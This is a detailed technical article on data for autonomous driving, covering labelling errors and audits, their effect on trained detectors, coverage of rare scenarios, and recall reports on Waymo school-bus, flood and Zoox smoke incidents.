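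Ren and colleagues use a simpler rule that treats a driving sample as a bad example if a takeover follows within six seconds, so no labeller has to look at the clip. But some takeovers are unnecessary, and unless another step filters them out, the rule marks good driving as bad. Test operators who record examples for the model make similar judgements while driving.

All these methods require someone to decide which traffic rules the car must follow strictly. That decision is the background to a serious claim about labelling at Tesla.

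### The claim about ignored road signs

In September 2024, Business Insider published a report based on interviews with 17 current and former Tesla labellers. Some said Tesla had told them to ignore "No Turn on Red" or "No U-Turn" signs, which meant they would not train the system to obey those signs. *Tesla Autopilot staff allegedly told to ignore road rules when training system (2024)*, published on 12 September, quotes a former worker who thought the idea was to make the car drive like a human rather than like "a robot that's just following the rules". Mulach reports that, according to one employee, managers sometimes listened to concerns about this and sometimes replied with words to the effect of "Mind your business and your pay grade".

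These articles all repeat Business Insider's interviews, so they count as one source. They also don't date Tesla's instruction. The date matters because Tesla moved to an end-to-end model in 2024, and the effect of ignoring a sign during labelling depends on the system's design. In a modular system, leaving a sign unlabelled could mean the perception module never reports it, though a map might still supply the restriction. An end-to-end model could learn to obey the sign by copying drivers who do, or to disobey it if labellers approve clips of drivers who turn anyway. Some headlines said workers had trained the cars to ignore signs, which goes further than the claim that workers did not train the cars to obey them.

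The instruction may have an innocent explanation. It may have applied to one project, such as lane lines, while another team labelled signs. Tesla may have planned to get turn restrictions from maps. The signs may also have been too difficult to label reliably, since some apply only at certain hours or to certain lanes, and a bad label can be worse than none. Because the clips came from many countries, a manager might have preferred to leave signs to people who knew the local law.

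The instruction is probably real, since more than one worker described it and named the same two signs. Tesla's reason for it is much less certain. The former worker who talked about driving like a human offered an interpretation ("I think the idea is") and may not have known what other teams were doing. But the reply about pay grades doesn't fit the innocent explanations well, because a manager who knew that another team was handling the signs could have said so. The project's written guideline, with its date and version, would show how widely the instruction applied and might give the reason.

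## Measuring label errors and their effect on the trained system

A company has no perfect set of labels to check its own against. To find errors, it can have other people relabel the same recordings, ask experts to inspect a sample, use software to flag suspicious labels, or compare the labels with measurements from another sensor, but each method misses some errors.

### Labelling the same recordings twice

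In the simplest audit, two labellers label the same clip without seeing each other's work. If they drew boxes, the auditor has to work out which boxes refer to the same object. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. Auditors often accept 0.5 as a match, which is lenient, because two boxes of the same size can be offset sideways by a third of their width and still pass.

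If the labellers made a judgement, such as whether a pedestrian is "relevant", the rate at which they agree can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two labellers each mark 95% of 1,000 objects as relevant, and they agree on 95% of the objects. If they had answered at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "relevant" 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time and "not relevant" 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, so they would have agreed on 90.5% of the objects on average.

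Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.47 is mediocre. Kappa is this low because each labeller marked 50 objects as not relevant, but only 25 of those were the same objects. If they had used each answer half the time and still agreed on 95% of the objects, kappa would have been 0.9.

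Kappa is good for detecting vague guidelines, but it measures agreement, not accuracy, so two labellers who follow the same clear but mistaken guideline can score a perfect 1. It is probably most useful for judgements about driving, which can't be checked against sensor data.

### What relabelling found in KITTI and Cityscapes

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four public image collections that researchers use to compare object detectors. Two of the collections, KITTI and Cityscapes, contain street scenes recorded from cars.

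The work had three stages. First, three people in turn put a dot on every object of a given class, including doubtful ones, and each could see and add to the earlier dots. Two people then drew or corrected a tight box around each dotted object. Finally, at least 11 people chose a class for each box or answered "can't solve". The researchers kept a record of how the votes were split, so a vehicle that 9 of 11 people called a car would start with a score of about 0.82 for "car". Experts removed duplicate boxes. Workers in India did 5,000 hours of labelling for the project, at €4.50 an hour.

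The new labels contain 60% more objects than the original ones in KITTI (63,348 against 39,597) and 5.1% more in Cityscapes. In both datasets, missing boxes were the most common error, followed by badly placed ones. Few boxes had the wrong class.

The KITTI figure needs care. KITTI's makers marked some areas as "don't care" regions and chose not to label the objects there, but the relabelling counted those objects anyway. Many of the others are only a few pixels tall. The researchers also report a stricter count, limited to objects at least 40 pixels tall with a vote score of at least 0.8 for one class. This stricter count still includes the "don't care" regions, so the two restrictions are separate, and their combined effect is large:

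| KITTI objects counted | Missing boxes | As a share of original labels | Badly placed boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22,710 | 57.4% | 7,167 |
| Outside "don't care" regions | 6,650 | 16.8% | 6,698 |
| Tall and clear | 961 | 2.4% | 2,174 |
| Tall, clear and outside "don't care" regions | 397 | 1.0% | 2,112 |

Most of the 57.4% therefore consists of objects that KITTI's makers left out on purpose or that are hard to see. The 397 in the last row look like plain mistakes. The finding about missing boxes also needs qualifying, because in KITTI they outnumber badly placed boxes only under the broadest count. In Cityscapes, missing boxes are still more common under the stricter count, at 3.6% against 2.1%. However, some missing boxes may be recorded as badly placed ones, because the box of an unlabelled pedestrian can overlap with that of a labelled pedestrian beside them.

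If a former labeller says that a company's dataset lacked labels for a third of the visible objects, the claim could be true and the omission deliberate. The company's labelling guideline would show which objects it meant to label.

### Expert review of samples

Experts can check a small random sample of labels more carefully than anyone could check the whole set. In the relabelling study, three experts searched 600 KITTI images for every visible object, including those in the "don't care" regions. The original labels omitted 41.5% of the objects, and the new labels, which took 5,000 hours of work, still omitted 11.6%. The experts also reviewed 849 boxes that appeared only in the original labels and accepted 594 as real objects that the relabelling had missed or discarded.

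An expert who checks only existing labels can find wrong classes and inaccurate boxes, but finding missing labels requires searching the whole image. Small samples also give imprecise estimates of the error rate. One expert checked the classes of 200 original KITTI labels and found 5 that were certainly wrong. That is 2.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. Estimating it to within half a percentage point would take nearly 4,000 labels.

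Label errors are even harder to measure in rare situations. If one label in 1,000 concerns a stopped school bus, a random sample of 200 labels has only an 18% chance of including at least one. An auditor who wants to measure errors in those labels has to sample them separately.

Experts also disagree with one another. The researchers asked three experts to rate objects in a KITTI sample as clearly, possibly or not members of a class. The sample deliberately included many doubtful cases. An individual expert's rating fell into the same category as the average of the three only 74% of the time.

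Suggestions can also sway labellers. In the main project, labellers saw a suggested class before they voted. When the researchers withheld it for 1,000 Cityscapes objects, support for that class dropped from 89% to 83%. Withholding it had no such effect in KITTI. Labellers took roughly twice as long per answer without the suggestion, so companies are tempted to show it.

### Software that looks for errors

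A cheaper approach is to run an object detector over the recordings and compare its output with the labels. Where the output includes a pedestrian and the labels have none, a person checks whether a pedestrian is there.

In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues checked the 896 original pedestrian labels in 1,497 KITTI images against a careful new set they had made as a reference. Excluding "don't care" regions and very small figures, they found 228 missing pedestrians and 156 badly placed boxes.

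They then measured how many errors the software would have led a reviewer to. One comparison covered 330 errors involving pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall whom the labellers clearly recognised. One detector's output pointed to 186 of them and another's to 260. With no minimum size, the software missed up to 66% of the errors. The method is limited mainly by the detector, because nobody is prompted to check when it misses the same pedestrian as the labeller.

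The researchers conclude that low-quality checking of the proposals added more errors to the labels than it removed. The quickest check asked 11 people a single question, whether the object was a pedestrian. It took about 38 seconds of work per box and introduced several hundred new errors. A better version took about 78 seconds. It asked separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, and collected extra votes in doubtful cases.

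Another option is to train a model to find label errors. Such a model needs examples of errors, which Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) produced artificially in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*. Their program randomly deleted some existing labels, gave others the wrong class and added labels for objects that did not exist. They then trained an error detector to spot these changes.

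The method found 95.8% of 3,106 artificial errors in Cityscapes images, and 40.2% of its proposals were correct. It found 70.4% of 459 real errors in the same dataset, but only 6.6% of its proposals were correct, so a reviewer would have to look at about 15 proposals to find one real error.

Part of this drop is not due to the detector. Real errors are rarer than the artificial ones were, so false alarms make up more of the proposals. The list of 459 is also incomplete, so some of the "false alarms" may be real errors that nobody had confirmed. Even a simple comparison method that had never trained on artificial errors saw its share of correct proposals fall from 12.3% to 3.4%. But the trained detector's share fell further, and it also found fewer of the errors, probably because the artificial errors are unrealistic. The program deleted reasonably sized objects at random, whereas people tend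 to overlook objects that are small, half hidden or in a crowd. A random change of class might relabel a car as a train, but a human labeller is more likely to confuse a car with a van.

The 70.4% is probably too high, since the researchers compiled the list of real errors by reviewing proposals from this detector and one other. The list therefore omits any error that both detectors missed.

The 2026 relabelling study produced a larger set of real errors and used it to compare several published error-detection methods. On the broad count, none beat simply ranking unmatched objects by the object detector's confidence. On KITTI, 57% of that ranking's proposals were correct, and it found 62% of the errors. Under the stricter count, a more elaborate method did better on KITTI, so the best method depends on which errors a company wants to find.

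### Comparison with other sensors

Relabelling cannot remove errors that every labeller makes. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) found such an error in two public driving datasets and in their own. The datasets use lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. A rotating lidar typically takes a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, and a car at motorway speed travels about three metres in that time. The label is a box that is supposed to show where the car was at one exact moment, but labellers apparently fitted it to the laser points they saw, which the sensor may have recorded slightly earlier or later.

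The researchers corrected the boxes using the time stamp on each laser point. Their program estimates a vehicle's speed, acceleration and rate of turn from several scans. It uses these estimates to move every point to where it would have been at the labelled moment. It then searches for the box that best fits the moved points and gives the vehicle a physically possible path. Some of the original boxes were as much as 2.5 metres out of place, and the errors were worst for fast-moving objects.

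Two labellers who both fitted the box to the visible points would have agreed almost perfectly, and so would an expert using the same display. The time stamps exposed the error because they did not depend on anyone's judgement. But sensor checks only work for physical quantities such as position and speed. Lidar data can't be used to judge whether a driver was right to brake.

### What a missing label teaches a detector

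An object detector proposes many boxes for each image and gives each one a probability of containing, for example, a pedestrian. During training, a program matches these boxes with the labels. If the labeller overlooked a person on a bench and the detector correctly proposes a box around them, that box matches no label. The program then treats the box as background and penalises the detector for predicting a pedestrian.

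A common formula for the penalty is −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability that the detector gave to "pedestrian". The penalty is about 0.1 if p was 0.1 and about 2.3 if p was 0.9, so the detector's most confident correct detections get the largest penalties. The program then adjusts the model's numbers to lower p, which also lowers it for other people who look similar. If p for such people falls below the developers' threshold, the car's software no longer reports them.

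Deliberate omissions do not necessarily have this effect. If developers set the training program to skip "don't care" regions, it does not penalize the detector for finding objects there.

A few accidental omissions do little harm if they are scattered, because correct labels for similar people outweigh them. If labellers miss a share m of some kind of pedestrian, the average penalty for that kind is

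−(1 − m) ln p − m ln(1 − p)

and it is lowest when p = 1 − m. With 8% of the labels missing, the detector would settle at a probability of 0.92, well above a typical threshold of 0.5.

Suppose a dataset shows 1,000 pedestrians, 100 of them seated, and 80 of the 1,000 have no label. If the labels are missing at random, the detector learns to give every pedestrian a probability of 0.92 and still finds them all. If all 80 missing labels are for seated people, perhaps because the guideline did not mention them, 80% of the seated people are unlabelled, so the detector learns to give them a probability of 0.2 and fails to report them. An audit that reported only the total error rate, 8%, would not distinguish the two cases.

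Training can also average out scattered errors in label placement, but not an error that every label shares, as with the stop line in the auto-labelling example. Real training doesn't follow this pattern exactly, because models have limited data and developers may weight the penalties differently.

### Training on corrupted and corrected labels

Researchers usually measure how much label errors harm a trained model with average precision, a score out of 100. The score rises when the model finds more of the labelled objects, locates them more accurately and makes fewer false detections.

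In *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction*, Blumberg, Merkert and colleagues (2026) studied a model that uses sensor data to draw the lane lines, road edges and pedestrian crossings around a car. The model's training labels come from an existing map, so an error in the car's estimated position puts the labels in the wrong place. The researchers simulated such errors in the training data of Argoverse 2, a public dataset, and left the test labels correct.

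| Training labels | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Correct | 45.8 |
| Half of them altered, with drift of up to 2 m and 1° | 43.1 |
| All of them altered, with the same drift | 38.9 |
| All of them altered, with the most harmful error tested | 27.0 |

Altering half the labels lowered the score by 2.7 points and altering all of them lowered it by 6.9, which suggests that correct labels partly compensate for bad ones. Errors in the car's heading did more harm than errors in its position alone. A 1° heading error shifts a lane line sideways by about half a metre at a distance of 30 metres.

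This study also compared two kinds of error in the car's estimated position. In one version, the estimate drifted steadily for several seconds before jumping back. In another, it jumped at random from moment to moment. The resulting label errors were similar in size, and so were the scores, at 41.1 for the drift and 42.1 for the random jumps. Errors that are consistent from one frame to the next were therefore not much worse, at least for a model that looks at one moment at a time. But each drift went in a random direction, so the drifts would largely have cancelled out across the dataset. The experiment did not test an error that always goes in the same direction, like the misplaced stop line.

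Wrong classes can also lower a detector's score. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) describes a detector trained with labels for only 10% of KITTI. It scored 47.16 with the original labels. When the researchers gave a random 20% of the objects the wrong class, the score fell to 35.91, and correcting most of those errors raised it to 42.55. This error rate is far higher than the 1% to 3% that the relabelling study found for classes in KITTI, so the experiment shows how sensitive a model can be to wrong classes but does not measure the effect of KITTI's real errors.

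The most direct way to test the effect of real label errors is to train the same detector on the original labels and on the improved ones. Penquitt and colleagues did this with three detectors. On Cityscapes, the improved labels raised the scores by 0.4 to 1.5 points when the test also used improved labels. The gain was modest, as expected for a dataset that was already fairly complete.

These experiments measured what a model detects in recordings. None of them tested the model while it controlled a car, so we can't tell from them how many more school buses or pedestrians a car would fail to stop for.

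### When the test contains the same error

A developer tests a detector by comparing its output with labels. If the same people prepared the training and test labels under the same guideline, both sets will probably contain the same kinds of errors, and the score will not reveal them.

Missing labels in test data can lead a company that trusts the test to choose the worse of two detectors. Suppose the test recordings show 1,000 pedestrians, including 100 seated people whom nobody labelled. A detector trained on labels with the same omission finds only the other 900 and gets a perfect score. A better detector finds all 1,000, but the 100 seated people count as false alarms, so only 90% of its detections are scored as correct.

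KITTI may have this kind of gap. Its original labels include 222 seated people and the new labels include 1,030, though some of the added labels may lie in "don't care" regions.

The choice of test labels greatly affected KITTI scores. Three of the six detectors compared below were trained on KITTI's original labels. The other three are general-purpose models that can look for any object named in words and had no special training on KITTI.

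| Detector | Trained on KITTI's original labels | Score on original test labels | Score on new test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | Yes | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8 | Yes | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Yes | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | No | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| YOLO-World | No | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | No | 9.3 | 9.6 |

Grounding DINO went from fourth place to first. The researchers describe the rankings as largely stable, which is fair for the two collections of everyday photographs but not for KITTI. On Cityscapes, all six scores rose by 2 to 10 points, and RT-DETR dropped from first to third.

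RT-DETR had learned KITTI's conventions, including which objects to leave out, and the new labels follow different ones, so its 27-point score on them is not a reliable measure of how well it detects objects. Small and distant objects explain much of the drop, but its score on large objects also fell, from 80.2 to 44.4. The researchers found no explicit labelling policy for KITTI and had to infer one from the labels, so they may have drawn boxes or divided classes differently from the original team.

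When trained on the new labels instead, the three trainable detectors gained between 27.5 and 34.1 points on the new KITTI test labels and lost between 36.3 and 44.0 on the original ones. On each set of test labels, detectors scored higher if they had trained on labels from the same set, so neither score could show which model was better. The researchers acknowledge that settling this would require a third set of labels or a different task.

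Smaller errors can matter when competing methods have similar scores. Justo Miro and colleagues report that the misplaced lidar boxes affected benchmark scores by more than a new method typically gains over the previous best. Some published improvements may therefore reflect how well a method reproduces the labelling error.

A company could look for shared errors in its own tests by having new people relabel part of the test set without seeing the old labels, using a new guideline written by a different author. If the test scores then changed sharply for one category, such as seated people or stopped school buses, engineers would need to inspect those clips to find out whether the old labels were wrong or the new guideline had different rules.

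## Covering rare traffic scenarios

Correct labels can't help with a situation that was never recorded. Suppose a situation occurs once per million miles on average and is equally likely in every mile. The probability that n million recorded miles contain no example is e^−n, which is about 37% for one million miles and 5% for three million.

The same formula shows what a company can conclude when something has never happened. If the true rate is r per mile, the probability of no events in n miles is e^(−rn). Setting that probability to 5% gives

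r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Under the statistical rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n miles of driving, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n per mile. If a fleet has driven three million miles without meeting a wrong-way driver, the company can be 95% confident that its cars will meet fewer than one per million miles on average, but it cannot conclude that they never will. If the fleet has met one, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 per million miles.

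Large fleets have an advantage in covering rare scenarios because they drive more miles. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, Waymo's cars drove almost 15 million miles a month in late 2025. At that pace, a once-per-million-miles event would occur about 15 times a month, and a once-per-100-million-miles event about every seven months. By comparison, a test fleet of 50 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would take 600 days to drive three million miles.

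These calculations treat all miles alike, but miles driven in Phoenix sunshine, however many, are a poor guide to driving in snow. A research engineer at a carmaker's supplier told Saeeda and colleagues that most datasets capture sunny conditions and that models struggle in rain or at night.

### How ordinary conditions combine

Many rare scenes are just unusual combinations of common things. In an invented example, a car meets a stopped school bus once per 2,000 miles. It is dark in 10% of these encounters, it is raining heavily in 3%, and another vehicle hides the stop arm in 5%. If the three conditions are independent, they coincide in 0.10 × 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.00015 of encounters, or about once per 13 million miles.

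Conditions are rarely independent, though. Heavy rain darkens the sky, and winter brings dark mornings. If half of the rainy encounters were also dark, the combination would occur once per 2.7 million miles, five times as often as if rain and darkness were independent. A developer who multiplies the separate percentages can therefore be badly wrong about which combinations deserve attention.

The number of combinations also grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no conditions produce more than a million. One compromise is to test every combination of any two conditions, such as rain in the dark and rain in daylight. Eight well-chosen scenes can cover these for all 20 conditions, but they can easily miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

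### Ways to fill a gap

Searching the fleet's recordings is usually the first step, because the scenes are real and the cars have already driven the miles. The main drawback is the review time. The archive that Waymo searched for its public dataset of difficult scenes covered about 6.4 million miles, so it would contain roughly six examples of a once-per-million-miles event. If the search program raised one false alarm per 1,000 miles, reviewers would have to watch 6,400 false alarms to find those six. At a minute per clip, that is about 18 hours of work for each useful one. The search also misses any event whose footage was not saved by an upload trigger.

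Developers can also stage a scene on a closed course. They could hire a school bus, extend its stop arm and pull a child-sized dummy across the road as many times as they like, with nobody at risk. Each new scene takes land, vehicles and staff, so the footage won't vary much. A hundred clips of one bus on one track are far less useful than clips of many different buses, and the model may learn to recognise the test track.

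Sending cars out to collect examples works well for things that happen on a schedule. At the invented rate above, recording 100 stopped school buses would take 200,000 miles of ordinary driving. A car that followed bus routes and met 20 stopped buses a day would need one school week, but its clips would all come from one district, with the same model of bus and the same few roads. Fires and flash floods don't happen on a schedule, and a car sent to look for them could endanger its crew or obstruct rescuers. Some companies also send test operators to provoke hard situations in ordinary traffic.

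Engineers can rerun a recorded encounter thousands of times in simulation, with changes such as moving the van that hides the stop arm, making the car arrive faster or adding a child. Building a good simulator is expensive, but each extra run costs little. However, a simulator contains only what its developers thought to include. It must also reproduce what the sensors would record, which is difficult for smoke, because it scatters laser pulses, and for standing water, because it reflects the sky. A model can therefore learn to handle simulated smoke and still fail in real smoke.

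Generated video is a newer option. An AI model trained on recordings produces new camera footage from a description, or turns a clear afternoon in an existing clip into a snowstorm. This is a cheap way to get scenes that no car has recorded and no engineer could safely stage. But the generator is likely to be least reliable on the rarest scenes, because its training data contained few of them. It might show a school bus with a stop arm that folds in an impossible way, or with lights that flash in a pattern no real bus uses. A driving model trained on that footage would learn the mistake. If developers also test on generated clips, the tests can contain the same mistake, so it is safer to reserve any real examples for testing.

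Real, well-chosen rare data can help a good deal. In the experiment by Ren and colleagues, training on takeover recordings raised the success rate by more than ten percentage points. But adding many rare examples can also make a model overreact. Suppose one in ten of the buses a car meets has its stop arm out, but developers have collected so many clips of these that the arm is out on half the buses in the training data. When the picture is too blurred to show whether the arm is out, the model will estimate a 50% chance that it is, although the true chance is 10%. The car may then stop for buses that are only waiting in traffic.

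Needless stops can also be dangerous. Understanding AI examined 78 serious crashes involving driverless Waymo cars and found that in 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Most of those Waymo cars had good reason to be stopped or slowing, but one had stopped because its software detected a possible emergency vehicle that may not have existed. Nothing links that detection to an excess of rare training examples, but the case shows how a false alarm could lead to a crash.

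### How developers measure coverage

A scenario catalogue is a list of situations that the system should handle, each with details that can vary, such as speed, lighting and the positions of other road users. Developers count the training clips and tests for each entry. They can use the counts to find empty entries, but the counts are less useful for deciding when an entry has enough examples, because 500 clips under "stopped school bus" might include none with a hidden stop arm.

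Developers can also limit the scenarios they have to cover by narrowing the operational design domain, which is the conditions in which a company approves its system to drive, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. A company whose cars don't drive in snow needs fewer snow clips, as long as the cars do stay out of snow. Understanding AI reports that in October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 near San Francisco. The Waymo stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. About two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

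How often a fleet discovers new kinds of situation gives some idea of how many remain. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of events. If reviewers have sorted 10,000 unusual events into types, and 40 of the types have only one event each, that chance is about 40 / 10,000, or 0.4%.

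This estimate depends on how finely the reviewers divide the types. If "animal on the road" is one type, the first kangaroo does not count as a new type. The estimate also assumes that future driving will resemble past driving, so it can't be used to predict what will happen in a new city. It covers how often new situations will occur, but not how dangerous they will be.

No method can show that a catalogue of scenarios is complete. By the rule of three, driving n miles can't rule out situations that occur less often than about 3/n per mile, and situations that are each rare can be common in total. Suppose there are 1,000 types of situation, each occurring once per 100 million miles. A fleet that drives three million miles has only a 3% chance of meeting any particular one, but it will meet about 30 of them in total. New situations can also appear as roads and vehicles change.

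### What a recall report can show

When a company recalls a vehicle or its software in the United States, it files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For robotaxis, a recall usually means a software update, and the cars may stay in service throughout. The report form has a field for the cause of the defect, but it is blank in the published reports on three failures from 2025 and 2026, which involved school buses, floodwater and smoke. Readers have to look for any explanation in the rest of the text.

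In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, Waymo says its remedy for cars that drove into freeway construction zones is new software that recognises the zones better and gives them more priority over other hazards. This suggests, but does not prove, that both perception and planning were at fault. More labelled clips of construction zones might improve perception but would not necessarily improve planning. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways because of continuing incidents, some in construction zones, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*.

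### Waymo and stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta repeatedly drove past school buses with their stop arms out. NHTSA describes an incident in Atlanta in which the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus and passed close to students getting off.

Waymo's explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company submitted that December for 3,067 vehicles. Its software has features that keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing or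 its stop arm was still out.

So the documented fault lies in prediction and planning. The cars were stopping or had already stopped, which suggests that perception had detected the bus. The remedy gave staying stopped for a school bus priority over getting out of the way. If the new prediction method was a trained model, a lack of training examples showing stopped buses with children crossing may still have contributed. But a design change could have had the same effect, and it is unclear from Waymo's report which was the cause.

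Waymo's data is unlikely to have a general shortage of school buses. In January 2026 the company's safety chief told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*) that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week. Testing can still miss a rare fault. If a new release fails in one encounter out of 1,000, a test with 1,000 encounters has a 37% chance of missing the fault, but a fleet with several thousand encounters a week will produce several failures a week.

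Waymo installed the new software on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo dated 24 November, referred to 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that the district's count had reached 23 by late January. Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025. Any of those nine that happened before the August release would need a different explanation from the one in the recall report.

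One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, described it in preliminary findings titled *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. Its software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

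More training data for the car could not have corrected the assistant's answer. It might have helped the software read the bus's lights reliably enough that it didn't need to ask, though Waymo may require the question as a precaution even when the software is fairly sure.

The best evidence that Waymo wanted more examples is its joint data collection with the school district, which a spokesperson described to The Independent as covering "various light patterns and conditions". This makes sense if the software had trouble with some buses' lights, but a careful company might collect such data anyway. The data collection does not show that missing recordings caused the earlier failures.

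Philip Koopman, a safety researcher, counts two failed fixes for Waymo's school bus problem. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he asks how anyone can be confident the next time a company announces that it has solved a problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

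This does not mean that the remedy made things worse, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, whereas NHTSA could count later incidents over a much longer period. A fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter before and after the remedy. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the regulator's document, notes that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

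Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, which is encouraging. But a citation generally requires a camera on the bus and someone to act on the video, and few school buses run in the summer. Even if Waymo's cars had met 3,000 buses able to record a violation and none had recorded one, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. Former Tesla labellers' accounts of FSD driving past school buses leave just as many possible causes open, and there are far fewer official documents to narrow them down.

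### Waymo and flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car away, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

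The software detected the flood water, but the car slowed down when it should have stopped. The documented fault is therefore in the car's response rather than in its recognition of the flood. One possible reason is that engineers didn't want cars to stop in fast traffic for every large puddle.

Another possibility is that the software could not tell how deep the water was. A camera records only the surface, so a labeller can mark "water" without knowing whether a car could get through. Useful labels would need a depth measurement or a record of what happened to vehicles that drove in. If Waymo had few clips with that information, its training data had a gap, but its report does not mention one. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so unlike in the school bus recall, Waymo does not attribute the problem to a single recent release.

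On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive. This narrowed the operational design domain and left the final remedy for later. These restrictions proved insufficient in May, when several Waymo cars got stuck in Atlanta. One was carrying a videographer for the city's newspaper, and the 20-minute commute took two and a half hours (AJC, 2026). Waymo told the paper that the streets had flooded before a flash flood advisory went out, which suggests that its restrictions depended partly on timely warnings.

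Waymo reopened its San Antonio service to passengers in September, after updates that it said improved how its cars detect floodwater and navigate around it. Detection may have been part of the problem, or Waymo may only have taken the chance to improve it. On 18 November the company suspended its Bay Area service during a storm, after one of its cars blocked a flooded junction in San Francisco. CBS News reported that another was disabled on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard. The April recall concerned faster roads, so these incidents may have had a different cause.

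### Zoox and smoke

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled all 105 of its driverless vehicles in July 2026. A week earlier, the top US road-safety official had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews (Reuters, *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke*, 2026).

The incident behind the recall happened on 20 June. According to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty vehicle drove into a fire scene that was obscured by heavy smoke and had no cones around it. The vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it backwards, and firefighters put out cones. Nobody was hurt.

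Zoox wrote that the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", which suggests at least a partial failure of perception. That makes a training gap more plausible here than in the two Waymo cases. Smoke is rare on roads, varies a lot in appearance and has no clear edges to guide a labeller drawing a box around it. But it also blocks cameras and scatters laser pulses, so the sensors may have recorded too little of the scene behind it for any model to use. Another possibility is that the software detected the smoke but had no rule for responding to it. The hard braking suggests that it detected something, but too late. The missing cones may also matter, if Zoox's vehicles relied on them to recognise an emergency scene.

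Zoox reviewed its records and found no other event of this kind. With only one event in n miles, the true rate could be as high as about 4.7/n, nearly five times the observed rate, or much lower.

Zoox began developing an update after the fire and installed it on 15 July, less than four weeks later. That left little time to record many real fires, but the company could have searched old footage, staged some smoke, used simulation or written a new rule. In its report, Zoox describes the update as improving an "existing capability", so it did not start from scratch. It spent more than two weeks investigating the root cause and discussed it with NHTSA, but the published report does not identify the cause.

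## Telling test operators when to take over

A company that lacks recordings of a difficult situation can send test operators out to encounter it. If the software makes an error there, the operator has to decide how long to let it continue. The company's instruction on this is its takeover policy, which affects what the recording shows and how much danger other people are in.

### What operators contribute

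Some operators drive the car themselves to produce examples for the model to imitate. An operator who stops completely at every stop sign gives the model a better example than the many customers who roll through.

When the software is driving, a takeover marks an error and supplies a correction. *DTCCL* (2025), a study of self-driving buses, treats each disengagement as a high-value training example, pairing a situation with the human driver's response. In *TakeAD* (2025), the model first learns to copy the corrections and then learns to prefer them to other behaviour. Those corrections came from an expert program driving in simulation, so nobody was at risk.

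Operators can also add written or spoken notes. A log shows that the operator braked, but may not show that she had seen a child's feet under a parked van. Notes also help engineers set aside takeovers that had nothing to do with the software's driving. Asking the operator is the simpler way to identify these if she has time to answer, but *DRARL* presents a program meant to recognise needless takeovers automatically, and tests it on 2,400 moments of normal driving treated as takeovers without a cause.

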